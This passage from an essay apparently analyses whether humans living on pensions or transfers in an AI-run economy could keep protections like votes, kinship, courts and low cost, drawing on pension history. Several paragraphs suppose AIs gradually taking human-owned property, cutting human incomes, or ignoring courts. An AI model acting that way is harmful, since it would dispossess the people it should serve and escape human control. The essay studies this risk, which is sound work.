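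The record of pension reforms and cuts is direct evidence only about pension promises, not about whether AIs would respect a shareholding. Poland's case is the most relevant to shareholdings, because the government took part of the assets in workers' pension funds and gave the workers pay-as-you-go rights in return. It took one kind of property without abolishing property in general, which suggests that owners may not treat every seizure as a threat to everything they own.

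Assadi's argument gives pensions much less protection than assets. As the court cases showed, American law does not treat a pension as ordinary property, and German law lets parliament reduce pensions. A pension cut therefore need not alarm anyone who owns land or shares. AIs that cared deeply about secure property could stop paying human pensions and still feel that their own property was safe.

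The fear of being next also protects less well against small losses than against total ones. Assadi says if humans deny AIs all rights, they may eventually fight a war and end up with less than they were supposed to get. He also thinks Thomas Jefferson's policy towards Native Americans, which aimed to take most of their land through partly forced sales, was economically rational, though he does not call it just. Governments that cut pensions usually did so by delaying increases, adding taxes and gradually changing the formula. Property can be reduced gradually too. A levy of 2% a year on human-owned shares might never look like confiscation, but it would take half of them in about 34 years.

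People with few assets would need transfers. Hanson expected some people to end up poor because they had not spread their investments widely enough, and to ask politicians for help. He thought taxing uploads and compensating the losers would be better than banning uploads, but he warned against especially heavy taxes on them. He also noted that, counted per copy, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. Workers who pay for today's pensions can expect a pension themselves, but uploads would get nothing back.

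Existing pay-as-you-go pensions could run into trouble much sooner, because they depend on taxes on human wages. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to live on within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He thinks wages could rise for many years first. Suppose wages are 60% of national income and pension contributions take 18% of wages, or 10.8% of national income. If wages fell to 20% of national income, keeping pensions at 10.8% would take 54% of wages. If national income doubled in the meantime, 27% of wages would preserve pensions' purchasing power. In Italy, the gap between pensions owed and contributions would widen automatically, because the state increases workers' notional accounts in line with national income, while contributions depend on wages. Governments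 could tax profits or AI systems instead, but pensions would then depend on taxpayers who may never expect to receive one.

### Which protections would carry over?

The table compares human retirees today with humans who depend on a pension or other transfer from an economy run by AIs.

| | Human retirees among workers | Humans among AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | A large minority of voters | All the votes if AIs have none, hardly any if every AI can vote |
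| Payers who will join the recipients | Almost all workers | Some AIs may become obsolete, but none will become human |
| Kinship | Many workers have retired parents | None, except for copies of human minds, but developers can train AIs to care about humans |
| Courts | Can order repayment, often late and in part | The same, as long as AIs obey them |
| Cost to each supporter | High and rising | Possibly very low |

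**Votes** would give humans a stronger position than any group of retirees has had, if only humans could vote. Assadi wants AIs to be able to own property and make contracts, and Salib and Goldstein would also let them sue for harm. If AIs got only these rights, they would be like foreign workers who pay for pensions but cannot vote. Beren expects humans to keep political power longer than economic power, and thinks the welfare state may well give people who no longer work some of the AI economy's surplus. But an election result has no effect unless someone carries it out, and AIs might be doing most of the work of government. Humans would also lose their advantage quickly if AIs got the vote. Hanson pointed out that copying would make it hard to keep one person, one vote. With 1,000 AIs for each human, humans would be 0.1% of the electorate.

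Workers support retirees partly because they expect to retire themselves, but this motive does not carry over well to AIs. Under the self-enforcing contract described earlier, a worker who refuses to support retirees risks losing her own pension. An AI runs a similar risk only if later AIs treat humans and obsolete AIs as members of the same group. Even among humans, the expectation of retiring has sometimes protected retirees too late. American workers in the 1940s expected to draw Social Security themselves, yet Congress let inflation erode benefits for a decade. A generation of AIs could likewise let human incomes shrink and restore the protection shortly before needing it themselves.

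**Kinship** might carry over to Hanson's ems, who would remember human lives and have human relatives. Other AIs would care about humans only if their training led them to. Assadi believes developers can already train AIs to care, citing Anthropic's model Claude, but expects their values to drift. Filan doubts that we can infer much about other companies' models from Claude. AIs would need to care only a little if they were numerous, as in the earlier example with 1,000 workers per retiree.

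Courts could still settle ordinary disputes over payments or land. They have protected small groups best, and humans might be such a group in a large AI economy. But the Greek government ignored its highest administrative court for 11 months. Salib and Goldstein doubt that humans and AIs could rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because there would be "no one left in the aftermath to sue" if one side broke it.

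Of the reasons to support retirees, low cost would apply most easily to AIs, if there were many of them for each human. But Congress did not protect pensions in the 1940s despite their low cost, and AIs that gave human welfare no weight would not support humans just because the cost was low. The cost might also rise. Barnett argues that a growing number of AIs could bid up the price of land, which can hold computers as well as crops. Food would then cost more, and a pension that rose only with the general price level might eventually be too small to buy enough of it.
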